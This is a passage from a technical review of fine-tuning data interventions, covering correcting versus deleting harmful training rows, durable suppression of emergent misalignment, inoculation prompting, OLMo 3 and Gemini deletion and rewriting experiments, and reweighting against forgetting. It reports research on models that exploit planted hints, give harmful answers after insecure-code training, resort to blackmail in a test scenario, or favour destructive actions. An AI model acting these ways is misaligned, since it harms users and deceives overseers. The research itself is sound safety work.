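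The clear exception is the last row, where answers from people had almost no effect. The people who asked the questions had accepted these answers, and most are presumably correct. Epifano attributes the benefit to correct data, but correctness can't be the whole explanation if correct answers from people don't help. Perhaps the model-written answers work better because their style is closer to the bad advice, so the model treats both as examples of how it should respond, but nobody has tested this. An explicit instruction to write like a careful, harm-avoiding assistant lowered the rate by only 0.85 points compared with neutral instructions (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

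Correcting the answers to the original questions may work somewhat better than adding new questions with good answers. Correction beat adding new medical questions by 3.7 points in the first three pairs of runs and by 6.6 in another three, though only the first difference was statistically clear. Answers to held-out medical questions were also 6.6 points better with correction. One reason might be that a language model wrote the new questions, so they may be less like real ones.

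The comparison is slightly biased against deletion. Every run took the same number of steps, so after a deletion the model trained on the remaining rows slightly more than once. Deleting 25% of the bad rows therefore reduced its exposure to bad advice by only about 14%, compared with 25% for correcting them. The bias probably matters little, because the run with people's forum answers also had 25% less exposure to bad advice and was hardly better than plain deletion.

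The adapter's small size is a more serious limitation. The adapter can change the layer's output in only one direction, so good and bad advice have to compete for it. A larger one might learn to tell the corrected questions from the uncorrected ones and fit both, as the large classifiers did with their conflicting examples. The rule of proportion would then fail. Correction still worked in the reward-hacking experiment, which used a much larger adapter across all layers. This is encouraging, but that experiment measured a different behaviour.

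### Choosing which rows to correct

Choosing the most harmful rows to correct helped a little. Correcting the 25% of medical rows that a judge model picked as most harmful lowered misalignment by 3.5 points more than correcting random bad rows (interval 1.5 to 5.5). The extra reduction was 2.2 points for Gemma 4, and there was none for financial advice.

Influence scores did worse than the judge at choosing which rows to correct. Epifano tried several attribution methods on the medical data and picked the one that performed best on ten groups of rows. On 20 new random groups, the correlation between that method's predicted effect of deleting a group and the actual effect fell from 0.87 to −0.05. Correcting the 685 rows it ranked highest gave a misalignment rate of 25.1%, no better than correcting random bad rows, while correcting the judge's top 685 gave 22.3%. The attribution took about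 12 hours on an H100 chip, and the judge cost a few dollars.

These results conflict with those of Paulo and colleagues, who found that influence scores beat the safety classifier. The choice of target responses may explain part of the difference. Epifano used 71 misaligned responses, 67 of them to a single question about gender roles. Paulo and colleagues used responses to all 44 of their test questions and contrasted the better and worse responses to each, which should isolate misalignment much better. The random groups also differed little in how much bad advice they contained, so any method had little to predict. Still, a developer who wants to correct rows doesn't need to predict the effect of deleting them, and a judge that reads the answers is a sensible first choice.

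### Repairing a model after training

A developer may discover the problem only after training. Epifano trained the models with a 28.5% misalignment rate for another 107 steps on one of three sets of 1,712 rows: the corrected medical answers, good answers to other medical questions, or more general conversations. The answers were of similar length across the sets.

| Further training | Misalignment |
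|---|---|
| None | 28.5% |
| General conversations | 14.9% |
| Good answers to other medical questions | 2.5% |
| Corrected answers to the original questions | 2.4% |

The corrections beat the general conversations by 12.5 points (interval 5.8 to 19.2). Whether they answered the original questions made no difference, as the two medical sets were 0.1 points apart (interval −1.5 to +1.3). A developer who has lost the harmful data could therefore still repair the model with good answers from the same field.

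The same 1,712 corrections had lowered misalignment only to 19.5% when they were part of the original mixture, where 5,137 rows of bad advice counteracted them. The repair data contained no bad advice. The general conversations were probably less effective because the misaligned model already predicted them well and so had less to learn from them. Its average loss started at 0.63 on the conversations and 1.49 on the corrected answers.

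The repair was incomplete, as medical answers still scored 10.5 points below the original model's even with the corrected data. Epifano also cites Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that harmless fine-tuning can remove misalignment on the standard questions but leave it in place for prompts that resemble the harmful training data. Epifano did not test such prompts or check whether the repair would last through further training.

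### Whether the repair lasts

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, tested this second point with two deliberately misaligned models. One cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint, such as a claim that an MIT researcher chose answer E. The other gives harmful responses to all kinds of questions after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The team suppressed each behaviour in several ways, then trained the models again on the original harmful data or on harmless reasoning problems.

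Their SFT method is closer to Epifano's repair than to rewriting the original data, because neither of its training sets contains corrected versions of the harmful rows. For the cheating model, it uses 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with honest reasoning and the right answer. For the insecure-code model, it uses 500 general safety questions with answers from Claude Opus 4.6.

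He and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses instead of supplying them. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Their own method, PEARL, adds a harder task, in which the model is given the beginning of a response from the misaligned model and rewarded for recovering. This is meant to help because a model that has only learned to start well may go wrong again as soon as its first few words change.

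For the cheating model, GPT-OSS-20B, the table gives the exploit rate, which is how often a hint makes the model switch to the wrong answer on questions it answers correctly without one. Training on cheating raised this rate from 26.1% to 70.3%.

| Method | After suppression | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
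| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The last column is from a separate test, not from training on top of the cheating examples. Harmless training brought back some of the cheating, but much less than further cheating examples did. In the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

The comparison is more informative for the insecure-code model because He and colleagues also trained the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had not been misaligned or repaired, on the same code. The table gives the share of misaligned responses, which was 29.5% before suppression.

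| Model or method | After suppression | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no suppression | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT on general safety answers | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| SFT on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| SFT on recoveries from bad beginnings | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO after a short round of SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after a short round of SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

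He and colleagues call the SFT repair fragile, but it left the model considerably more resistant to insecure code than the original model, so the 500 safety answers did more than hide the misalignment. Training on secure code, the closest method in this comparison to correcting rows, was the least durable of the SFT methods even though it used 6,000 examples. Further training on harmless reasoning problems did not bring the misalignment back, and after SFT it lowered the misalignment rate from 3.6% to 0.9%.

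Reinforcement learning accounts for much of PEARL's advantage over SFT. Without the initial round of SFT, GRPO still had 3.2% misalignment after 18,000 examples. When it sampled as many responses per prompt as PEARL, it reached 1.5%, while PEARL reached 0.1%. Recoveries from bad beginnings helped much less in SFT, so the training method seems to matter more than the harder starting points. The reinforcement learning runs also used a higher learning rate than SFT, which could explain part of the difference. PEARL's reward came from the same judge model that scored the final responses, but PEARL also led when three other judges scored them.

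These experiments repair a model that has already learned the behaviour, so they don't show whether a model trained on corrected rows from the start would resist harmful data later.

### Gradient ascent in practice

He and colleagues also tried gradient ascent, which gives the harmful examples a negative weight. To limit the damage, they trained at the same time on normal examples with five times the weight. Gradient ascent was still the least reliable method. In GPT-OSS-20B, the cheating model's exploit rate fell only from 70.3% to 44.7%. In Qwen3-4B it fell to 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of questions with a hint correctly, so it had stopped choosing the hinted answer without learning to choose the correct one.

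For the insecure-code model, the result depended on which text received the negative weight. Gradient ascent on the insecure code lowered misalignment to 4.3%, close to the result for SFT, and the reduction was about as durable. Gradient ascent on the model's own harmful responses raised misalignment slightly, to 32.1%.

### Changing the prompt instead

A developer can also keep the bad response and change the prompt. Inoculation prompting, introduced in 2025, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour. He et al. trained the original GPT-OSS-20B on the insecure code with a system prompt that described it as a malicious, evil assistant, then tested it with the standard prompt. 3.4% of its responses were misaligned, compared with 29.5% for the model trained without the instruction. The usual explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the bad code, so the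 model has less reason to change its default behaviour. Nobody has to write new responses, but the model still learns to produce insecure code and learns nothing about writing secure code. The protection also weakened with later training, and after 18,000 insecure-code examples without the instruction, 16.2% of the model's responses were misaligned. He et al. tested the model only with the standard system prompt, so it isn't clear how it would behave if a user described it as malicious again.

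## Seven behaviours of OLMo 3 that deletion hardly changed

In the emergent misalignment experiments, the harmful rows came from a single source and the researchers knew which ones they were. Most of a chat model's behaviours are harder to trace. A model that tells users their feelings are valid may have learned this from a few dozen sympathetic responses, from the general tone of thousands of others, or before fine-tuning began. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, looked for the training examples behind seven behaviours of OLMo 3, deleted them and retrained the model. For every behaviour except refusal, deleting these examples did no better overall than deleting random ones.

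### A cheap version of the fine-tuning run

OLMo 3 suits this kind of experiment because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data, intermediate checkpoints and recipes (Ai2, 2026). Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter model after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT. OLMo 3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens and concentrates on maths, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning.

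Full SFT would have taken too much compute to repeat dozens of times, so the researchers added a rank-64 LoRA adapter to all 32 layers and trained it on 1% of Dolci-Think, the SFT dataset for the version of OLMo 3 that reasons before it answers. This sample of about 25,000 documents preserved the balance between categories and left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens.

The seven behaviours were ones on which the fine-tuned model differed from the mid-trained model:

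- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

Each behaviour had 100 test questions and a scoring rubric, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied. Rosser and Lee used four families of selectors to choose documents for deletion. The first was the influence score, computed with EK-FAC. The second was a probe, trained to distinguish synthetic responses that scored high on the rubric from those that scored low. For the third, they measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on questions that bring out the behaviour, then looked for documents whose activations had shifted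 in the same direction. The fourth was a judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, which scored every document between −5 and 5.

### Targeted and random deletion

Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10% or 25% of documents in each ranking, retrained from the mid-trained model, and compared the result with deleting the same number of random documents. Deleting 10% left every behaviour except refusal about as strong as before, and no selector reliably did better than random deletion at either 10% or 25%.

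The clearest example is "your feelings are valid", which the model said just as often after the team deleted 2,500 of the 25,000 documents, chosen for their supposed contribution to the phrase. Only 1.2% of the documents contain the word "feeling", and about 0.2%, or 50 documents, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Rosser and Lee don't report how many of those 50 they deleted. A keyword search would have been a useful additional way to choose documents, since it could have found and removed all 50 with almost no effort.

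Deleting the top-ranked documents from the probe for ethical frameworks did reduce the behaviour, but this was because the run had failed to turn the model into much of an assistant. The retrained model scored like the mid-trained model on all the other behaviours too. Anyone who measured only ethical frameworks would have mistaken the failed run for a successful deletion.

For the both-sides behaviour, the team also deleted more and more documents in the order of the judge's ranking. This weakened the behaviour, but deleting the same number at random always weakened it just as much. The effect depended only on how much fine-tuning data remained.

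Targeted deletion did change refusal. The probe and the judge were the best at selecting which examples to delete, and the probe needed much less compute. Deletion barely affected refusals in Luo and colleagues' experiment, but they deleted only 2.5% of their data, which probably left most of the refusals in. Deleting 10% or 25% could remove most of them. Refusals are also easier to find than a political leaning, since they mostly follow recognisable kinds of request.

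### A control with a known source

The failures could mean that the selectors don't work. Rosser and Lee tested this on a mixture of 6,000 documents of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each selector to delete half of the mixture, then asked each retrained model eight questions 100 times.

| Selector for the 6,000 deleted documents | Finance documents left | Share of remaining data | Misaligned answers |
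|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 6,000 | 50% | 18.72% |
| Random | 2,981 | 50% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 29% | 12.15% |
| Activation | 1,942 | 32% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 24% | 2.65% |
| Judge | 163 | 3% | 0% |
| Known source | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The judge found 97% of the finance documents, and deleting its picks removed the misalignment completely. EK-FAC hardly beat random deletion. It deleted more finance documents than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. With 800 answers per model, sampling error can't explain that gap. Either EK-FAC missed the documents that mattered most or the two training runs happened to turn out differently.

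This rules out the simplest explanation, that the selectors or the retraining code were broken. But the task was much easier than the main experiment, because half of the data was harmful, the harm was obvious to a reader, and the team could delete exactly as many documents as were harmful. A judge that can identify reckless financial advice may still be unable to identify which coding solutions make a model slightly more liberal.

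The judge's instructions may also have suited some behaviours badly. Apart from the rubric, the instructions were the same for every behaviour, which was to ignore the topic and look for indirect signals such as deference to the user, uncritical compliance and excessive hedging. Hedging is relevant to presenting both sides, but deference has little to do with bold text. Counting the bold markers would be a better way to select examples for that behaviour.

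### Removing the bold markers

Rosser and Lee also used bold text to test rewriting. In the training data, pairs of asterisks mark text as bold, so they could remove the asterisks and leave every word in place. The share of the retrained model's answers that used bold did not fall. Of the language-model experiments covered so far, this is the most direct evidence against rewriting, because the edit was exact and needed no selector.

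One possible objection is that the edit only removed a cue and did not teach the model to write plain text. The loss suggests otherwise. Suppose the model gives a probability of $p$ to a bold marker at some point in a response, and the edited text continues with an ordinary word. If $z$ is the model's raw score for the marker, then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p,$$

so a training step lowers that score, and lowers it most where the model was most confident that bold would follow. Every such place in the edited data is a small lesson in not using bold. In this respect the edit is a real case of aligned rewriting, with plain text as the target behaviour.

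The lesson might not have shown up in the answers for other reasons too. The edited responses kept their headings and lists, and a model that learns to use these may also add the bold text that usually accompanies them. Many of the documents are solutions to coding or maths problems, so a model could learn to write those without bold and still use it when giving advice. By contrast, Luo and colleagues replaced whole responses, as did Epifano, and in their most effective runs many of the prompts resembled the test questions.

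The measure is also insensitive, because it counts an answer as using bold if bold appears anywhere in it. If each answer has ten places where bold would be natural, and the model uses it at each place independently with probability $q$, the share of answers with any bold is $1 - (1-q)^{10}$. Halving $q$ from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers this share only from 99.9% to 94.4%. Counting the bold passages in each answer would show whether the edit had a partial effect.

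A more basic doubt is which documents the team edited. According to the post, the team removed every bold marker from the training data. A commenter who attempted a quick replication understood that the team had edited only the coding data, and found that removing bold from "the right data" did help. If the commenter is correct about the edit, the original result shows little, because the model could still have learned to use bold from the rest of the data. The commenter also could not reproduce the starting point. In the original experiment, fine-tuning raised bold use from 29% of answers to 96%, but in the replication the mid-trained model already used bold in 69% of its answers when the questions were in chat format. The replication relied on Claude and used different questions, and the commenter warned that it might be wrong in subtle ways. Until somebody repeats the experiment with a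 clear record of the edited documents, the original result is only a reason for caution about rewriting.

Experiments by Bhalla and colleagues give another reason to be surprised by the bold result. They planted unwanted traits in preference data and then tried to prevent the model from learning them. Removing the relevant tokens was less reliable for broad, diffuse traits, but they consider it a natural choice for a feature that occupies only a small part of a response, as bold text does. In their experiments, though, the planted examples themselves had raised the trait above its normal level, whereas OLMo 3 may have learned to use bold long before the fine-tuning that Rosser and Lee edited.

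### A diffuse signal or an earlier persona

Rosser and Lee suggest two reasons why deletion hardly changed these behaviours. The fine-tuning data might teach them through faint signals spread over nearly all the documents, so that no small set is responsible. Or the mid-trained model might already have the behaviours as part of an assistant persona, a character it can play, and fine-tuning might only make it play that character more consistently. The second explanation fits a common view, summarised in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), that post-training selects a default assistant from the personas a pretrained model can simulate.

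A simple formula shows why deletion would fail if the persona explanation is right. Let $a$ be the probability that the model acts as an assistant at all, and $b$ the probability that it shows the behaviour when it does. If the behaviour appears only in assistant-like answers, its overall rate is

$$r = a\,b.$$

Earlier training has already set $b$, and almost any chat data raises $a$. On a test of whether an answer was usable and in role, the mid-trained model passed 14.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 49%. This increase alone would make a behaviour 3.4 times as common, even if no document taught it. Deleting the documents that show the behaviour would then have little more effect than deleting any others.

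To test the explanations, the team fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. They also had the mid-trained model answer after starting its reasoning with "Okay, ", a common opening that helps it stay on task. In another test, they cut off the fully fine-tuned model's answers just before the behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them.

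| Behaviour | Targeted deletion beats random | Coding data alone | Reasoning starts with "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, China-friendly | No | Behaviour appears | Closes the gap to the fine-tuned model |
| Bold text | No | Appears, but weaker | Gap remains |
| Validating feelings | No | Appears, but weaker | Gap remains |
| Refusal | Yes | No increase | No increase |

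The persona explanation looks better for the four behaviours in the first row, because a single word at the start of the reasoning brought them out without any fine-tuning. The coding result is weaker evidence because it fits both explanations, as Rosser and Lee point out. Coding solutions might carry faint traces of the same political leaning, since language models wrote them too. The continuation test is also less conclusive than it looks, because an answer that stops just before "on the other hand" already makes that continuation likely.

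By contrast, coding data did not teach the model to refuse, and the opening word did not bring refusal out. The model began to refuse when the team supplemented the coding data with the quarter of the documents that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal. It refused more than a model trained on everything except the top 10%. The team did not try a random quarter for comparison, so the experiment does not show whether the ranking mattered, but it does confirm that documents in the fine-tuning data teach refusal.

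Validating feelings doesn't fit either group. The continuation test suggested that fine-tuning taught it, yet deletion could not remove it. The training signal is plausibly spread across the many responses that sympathise with an unhappy user without using the word "valid". A model could learn the general attitude from them and supply the phrase itself.

### Starting before mid-training

Kyle O'Brien, who works on AI safety at Geodesic Research, commented that much of OLMo's mid-training data resembles the later SFT data. A former head of post-training for OLMo had told him that the two stages were becoming less distinct. Rosser and Lee also note in the post that the mid-training data include the Tülu 3 mixture, which the developers used to build part of the later SFT data. The deletions may therefore have removed documents similar to ones the model had already been trained on.

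For this reason they repeated some of the experiments from the checkpoint before mid-training. That model could barely act as an assistant, passing the usability test 0.6% of the time, and the opening "Okay" did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. Deletion worked somewhat better than before for the two behaviours they tested, presenting both sides and validating feelings. The largest improvement was for validating feelings, after deleting 10%. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of documents also reproduced the behaviours less completely than it had after mid-training.

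The persona explanation predicts both changes, since a model without mid-training should depend more on the fine-tuning data. But the effect of deletion was still small, so mid-training can't be the only cause. Pretraining text also contains many conversations with chatbots, and a signal spread across the SFT data could account for the rest. The comparison is also flawed because the models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants in general, as with the failed run for ethical frameworks.

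Another commenter, who had worked on a paper about "phantom transfer", combined the two explanations. In that paper, a model picked up a hidden preference, such as one for Catholicism, from another model's responses, even after the researchers had removed every response that seemed to express it. The commenter guessed that the features that bring out a persona are spread across the text in ways people can't interpret. A co-author of the OLMo 3 post replied that the effect might be less mysterious, and that a real expert on Catholicism might notice a slight bias in every document.

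*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found something similar in records of AI agents at work, generated by a model with a harmful disposition. Removing the harmful actions did not remove the extra misalignment in models trained on the remaining data, but generating harmless records from the start reduced it. This supports the idea that the signal is spread throughout the data, at least when the model that wrote the data has the unwanted trait.

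### Replacing the responses to a few hundred prompts

An experiment with Gemini compared deletion with rewriting on the same prompts. It started from the observation in Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) that Gemini models with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished products on safety tests. Filtering the SFT data worked badly, although this observation had made it seem a promising way to make Gemini safer. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) investigates the poor results.

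The team took the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 random prompts from OLMo 3's SFT data. They trained it either on the original responses, which two other reasoning models had written, or on new responses to the same prompts from Gemini 3.1 Pro or the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. After training on the Gemini responses, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both behaviours largely disappeared when the responses came from any of the other sources. Since the prompts and the pretrained model were the same, the responses must have caused the difference.

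They then tested changes to two small groups of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two responses mentioned a date, and for 540, at least one involved role-play. Starting from the data with Gemini's responses, they either deleted one of these groups or replaced its responses with those from the OLMo data.

| Change to the Gemini responses | Doubts about the date | Blackmail |
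|---|---|---|
| Delete the matching prompts | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| Replace the matching responses | Behaviour removed | Behaviour removed |

(The date column refers to the prompts with date mentions and the blackmail column to those with role-play.)

Deletion failed even though these prompts mattered, because the remaining Gemini responses were enough to teach the behaviour. Google DeepMind describes this as neighbouring behaviour leaking in to fill the gap. The replacement responses prevented this by showing the model what to do in exactly those situations. A behaviour can therefore be changed even when its signal is diffuse, since a few hundred good examples outweighed the effect of the other 9,000 or so responses.

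As the team replaced random OLMo responses with Gemini ones, doubts about the date increased smoothly, while blackmail appeared with fewer Gemini responses. Gemini's responses to 89 prompts involving refusals, under 1% of the data, were enough to increase blackmail. A third behaviour, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended mainly on the prompts and hardly at all on which model had written the responses, so replacing responses would probably not have fixed it.

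These results count against the strongest version of the persona explanation, in which pretraining fixes the behaviour and any chat data would bring it out. They don't refute it for OLMo 3's liberal leaning or its habit of presenting both sides, which nobody has tested in this way. Someone who co-wrote the OLMo 3 post singled out the Gemini experiments in a comment as a good way to tell the explanations apart. The obvious next step is to replace the responses to a few hundred political questions in Dolci-Think and see whether the leaning changes.

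### Limits of the reduced run

The small training run may understate how well deletion works. The fine-tuned model passed the usability test 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3, which trained on about 100 times as much data. A small adapter trained on 25,000 documents has less opportunity to learn new behaviours, so more of the change is likely to come from bringing out behaviours the model already had. In a full run, the model might learn more from the documents, and deleting them might then have a larger effect. The full dataset would also contain about 5,000 documents with the "valid" pattern instead of 50, so a selector would have to miss far fewer of them to be useful.

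Rosser and Lee also seem to have trained one model for each condition. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests how much that can matter. The study tested whether models inherit a preference for destructive actions from another model's filtered records. When an automated filter removed one record out of 1,200, the rate in one of the three trained models rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Variation of this size could hide a selector's modest advantage or create one by chance. It is a less convincing explanation for failures across six behaviours and four families of selectors.

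An author acknowledged in the discussion of the post that the results don't apply to pretraining. Deletion can work very well at that stage. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text while training models from scratch. This reduced their largest model's medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have. Those models had no earlier stage in which to learn medicine, whereas OLMo 3 had already done most of its training before fine-tuning.

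## Limiting what fine-tuning makes a model forget

Fine-tuning a model on one task can damage its unrelated abilities, a common problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ordinary fine-tuning on maths problems raised the score of the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, from 26% to 67%. But its score on MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, fell from 38% to 18%. Mixing in some of the original training data would help, but companies that release models often keep that data private.

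These figures come from *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025). Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues prevented most of the damage by changing only the weights of the fine-tuning examples. Reweighting works much better for limiting forgetting than it did for abstention or refusal.

### Favouring easy examples

Sanyal and colleagues first measure the pretrained model's loss $\ell_i$ on each fine-tuning example. They then train with the weights

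$$w_i = e^{-\ell_i/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the median of those losses. An example with a loss near zero gets a weight near 1, one with the median loss gets 0.37, and one with three times the median loss gets 0.05. The weights stay fixed throughout training. The formula comes from a trade-off, since it minimises the weighted average of the pretrained losses plus a penalty for concentrating the weight on a few examples.

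Many earlier schemes instead favour examples with a high loss, to speed up learning, but those examples pull the model furthest from its starting point. Easy examples have small gradients whatever their weight, so the method probably works mostly by giving less weight to the hard ones.

The table shows accuracy after training on 395,000 maths examples. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. The L2 penalty grows as the parameters move away from their pretrained values.

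| Model and training | Common sense | MMLU | MBPP (code) | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, before fine-tuning | 57.2% | 49.6% | 28.4% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 55.1% | 45.6% | 16.8% | 63.4% |
| L2 penalty | 57.0% | 48.4% | 24.8% | 62.9% |
| Easy examples favoured | 57.6% | 49.3% | 26.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before fine-tuning | 54.5% | 54.3% | 38.0% | 26.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50.7% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 67.0% |
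| L2 penalty | 53.6% | 51.3% | 33.6% | 66.9% |
| Easy examples favoured | 54.3% | 51.9% | 36.0% | 65.6% |

The weights preserved most of the models' other abilities and lowered maths scores by only 0.8 and 1.4 points. The L2 penalty did almost as well, and the two can be combined. Adding the weights to LoRA training of Gemma improved all four scores. Image classifiers lost more accuracy on new tasks. A ResNet-50 network kept 76% accuracy on its original task instead of 37%, but scored 5.5 points lower on the new ones.

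Maths performance may also fall more than these results suggest. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DRIVE*, tested the same weights on three language models. The models again kept their general abilities, but they scored 3.0 to 4.6 points lower on GSM8K than after ordinary fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to get the best results from this one.

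### Why the weights slow the drift

Sanyal and colleagues explain the effect with linear regression. Let $\theta_*$ be the pretrained parameters, $\tilde\theta_*$ the best parameters for the new task, and $e = \theta_* - \tilde\theta_*$ the gap between them. The pretrained model's squared error on a new input $x$ is $(e^\top x)^2$, so the example's weight is

$$w(x) = e^{-(e^\top x)^2/\tau}.$$

(The base of the exponential is e.) Inputs get a weight near 1 where the two tasks agree and very little weight where they disagree. The weighted data therefore contain little information about the direction the model would have to move.

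Gradient descent learns along a direction at a speed proportional to how much the inputs vary in it. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the weights multiply this variation by $\mu^3$ along the gap and by $\mu$ in every other direction, where

$$\mu = \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{\tau + 2\lVert e\rVert^2}}.$$

With $\tau$ at the median loss, $\mu^2$ is about 0.185 however large the gap is, so learning along the gap is more than five times slower than in other directions. At the learning rates that Sanyal and colleagues treat as comparable, unweighted training closes the gap in one step, while weighted training closes 18.5% of the remaining gap at each step and leaves 36% after five steps.

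Stopping partway is useful because the model has to do both tasks. If the error on each task is the squared distance from its best parameters, the total error is $\lVert e\rVert^2$ at either task's solution and half that midway between them. In this simplest case, the weighted model moves along the straight line between the two solutions, so a developer could get the same result by averaging the old and new models' parameters. Sanyal and colleagues also analyse correlated inputs, for which the path is not straight.

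The weights only delay the drift. With enough steps, the weighted model also reaches $\tilde\theta_*$, just as importance weights lose their effect in long training runs. The weights therefore help only if training stops early enough.

### Adjusting the weights during training

Fixed weights mute a hard example for the whole run, even if it contains what the model most needs to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore change the weights as training goes on. Each example's score combines its loss under the pretrained model and its loss under the current one:

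$$c_i = -\lambda\,\ell_i^{\text{pre}} + (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i^{\text{now}}.$$

During training, $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0, so the model starts with easy examples and ends with those it still gets wrong. The full method also favours examples that are unlike the others. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.0% on GSM8K, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. It averaged 57.5% on the general tests, compared with 49.5% after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.1% for the pretrained model. Fixing $\lambda$ at 1 gave 73.2% in maths and 58.4% on the general tests, while fixing it at 0 gave 79.8% and 52.2%. The weights therefore had a substantial and predictable effect, unlike in the abstention experiments.

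ADAPT, introduced by Zhao, Chen and colleagues in *Rethinking Data Curation in LLM Training* (2026), also adjusts the example weights during training. According to *DataFlex* (2026), it bases each example's weight on its similarity to a set of validation examples. With the same amount of computation, ADAPT did better across a range of benchmarks than selecting or mixing the data beforehand, in both pretraining and instruction tuning. These results are evidence of better generalisation, which is related to forgetting, but they don't show how much of its earlier ability a model kept.

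Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning*, weight examples by how much they should help on a small holdout set of good examples, $D$. They compare the loss on a training response with and without similar holdout examples in the prompt:

$$s(x, y) = \ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, D).$$

The score is high if seeing good examples makes the response easier to predict. The method rescales the scores within each batch to weights between 0 and 1. GPT-4o judged which of two models gave answers closer in meaning to the desired ones. In SFT, the weighted models won 71–85% of comparisons with unweighted ones. They roughly tied with models trained using RHO-Loss, an older method that trains a separate model on the holdout set. The weighting added about 1.5% to the training time, compared with 10% for RHO-Loss.

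Zhang and colleagues usually computed the scores once, before training. Updating them three to nine times won only 51–53% of comparisons against computing them once, so most of the benefit came from the initial weights. Weighting examples by score also worked better than keeping only the highest-scoring ones. However, the test measures how well a model learned the desired answers, not what it forgot.

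Updating the example weights frequently can even do harm when they are calculated from the model being trained. *PriFT* (2026) reports that such weights change quickly early in fine-tuning and reinforce the model's new biases. A frozen copy of the pretrained model gave a better signal, which supports how Sanyal and colleagues calculate their weights.

### Learning from someone else's demonstrations

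A developer can also keep hard examples at full weight but rewrite the responses to be closer to what the model would write itself. *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) derives this approach from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model is a policy for choosing tokens. In SFT, it learns from responses from another policy, such as a human expert or a larger model.

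The standard correction for this mismatch is importance sampling. To estimate an average over the model's own responses from someone else's, it weights each response by how much more often the model would have written it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}\, r(y)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the source of the demonstrations, and $r$ is the quantity being averaged. The formula is exact on average but can be very unreliable in a finite sample. Suppose a maths problem can be solved with algebra or with a diagram. Experts use algebra 99% of the time, and the model uses each method half the time. An algebra solution then has a weight of $0.5/0.99 \approx 0.51$, and a diagram solution $0.5/0.01 = 50$. If a sample of 100 expert solutions contains one diagram, that solution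 counts for as much as the other 99 together. The table shows estimates of how often the model draws diagrams, based on samples like this.

| Diagrams among 100 expert solutions | Probability | Estimated share for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 1 | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 18% | 100% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 150% or more |

The right answer is 50%. The variance of this estimate is 99 times that of an estimate from 100 of the model's own solutions. Longer responses make the problem worse because the weight is the product of the ratios for each token. If the model is 1.1 times as likely as the expert to write each of 100 tokens, the response's weight is almost 14,000. Rewriting the demonstrations to resemble the model's own output brings the ratios closer to 1 before training starts.

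### Solutions in the model's own words

Zhao and colleagues applied this idea to about 48,000 maths problems with expert solutions.

1. The model attempts each problem ten times. If any attempt is correct, a randomly chosen correct one replaces the expert solution.
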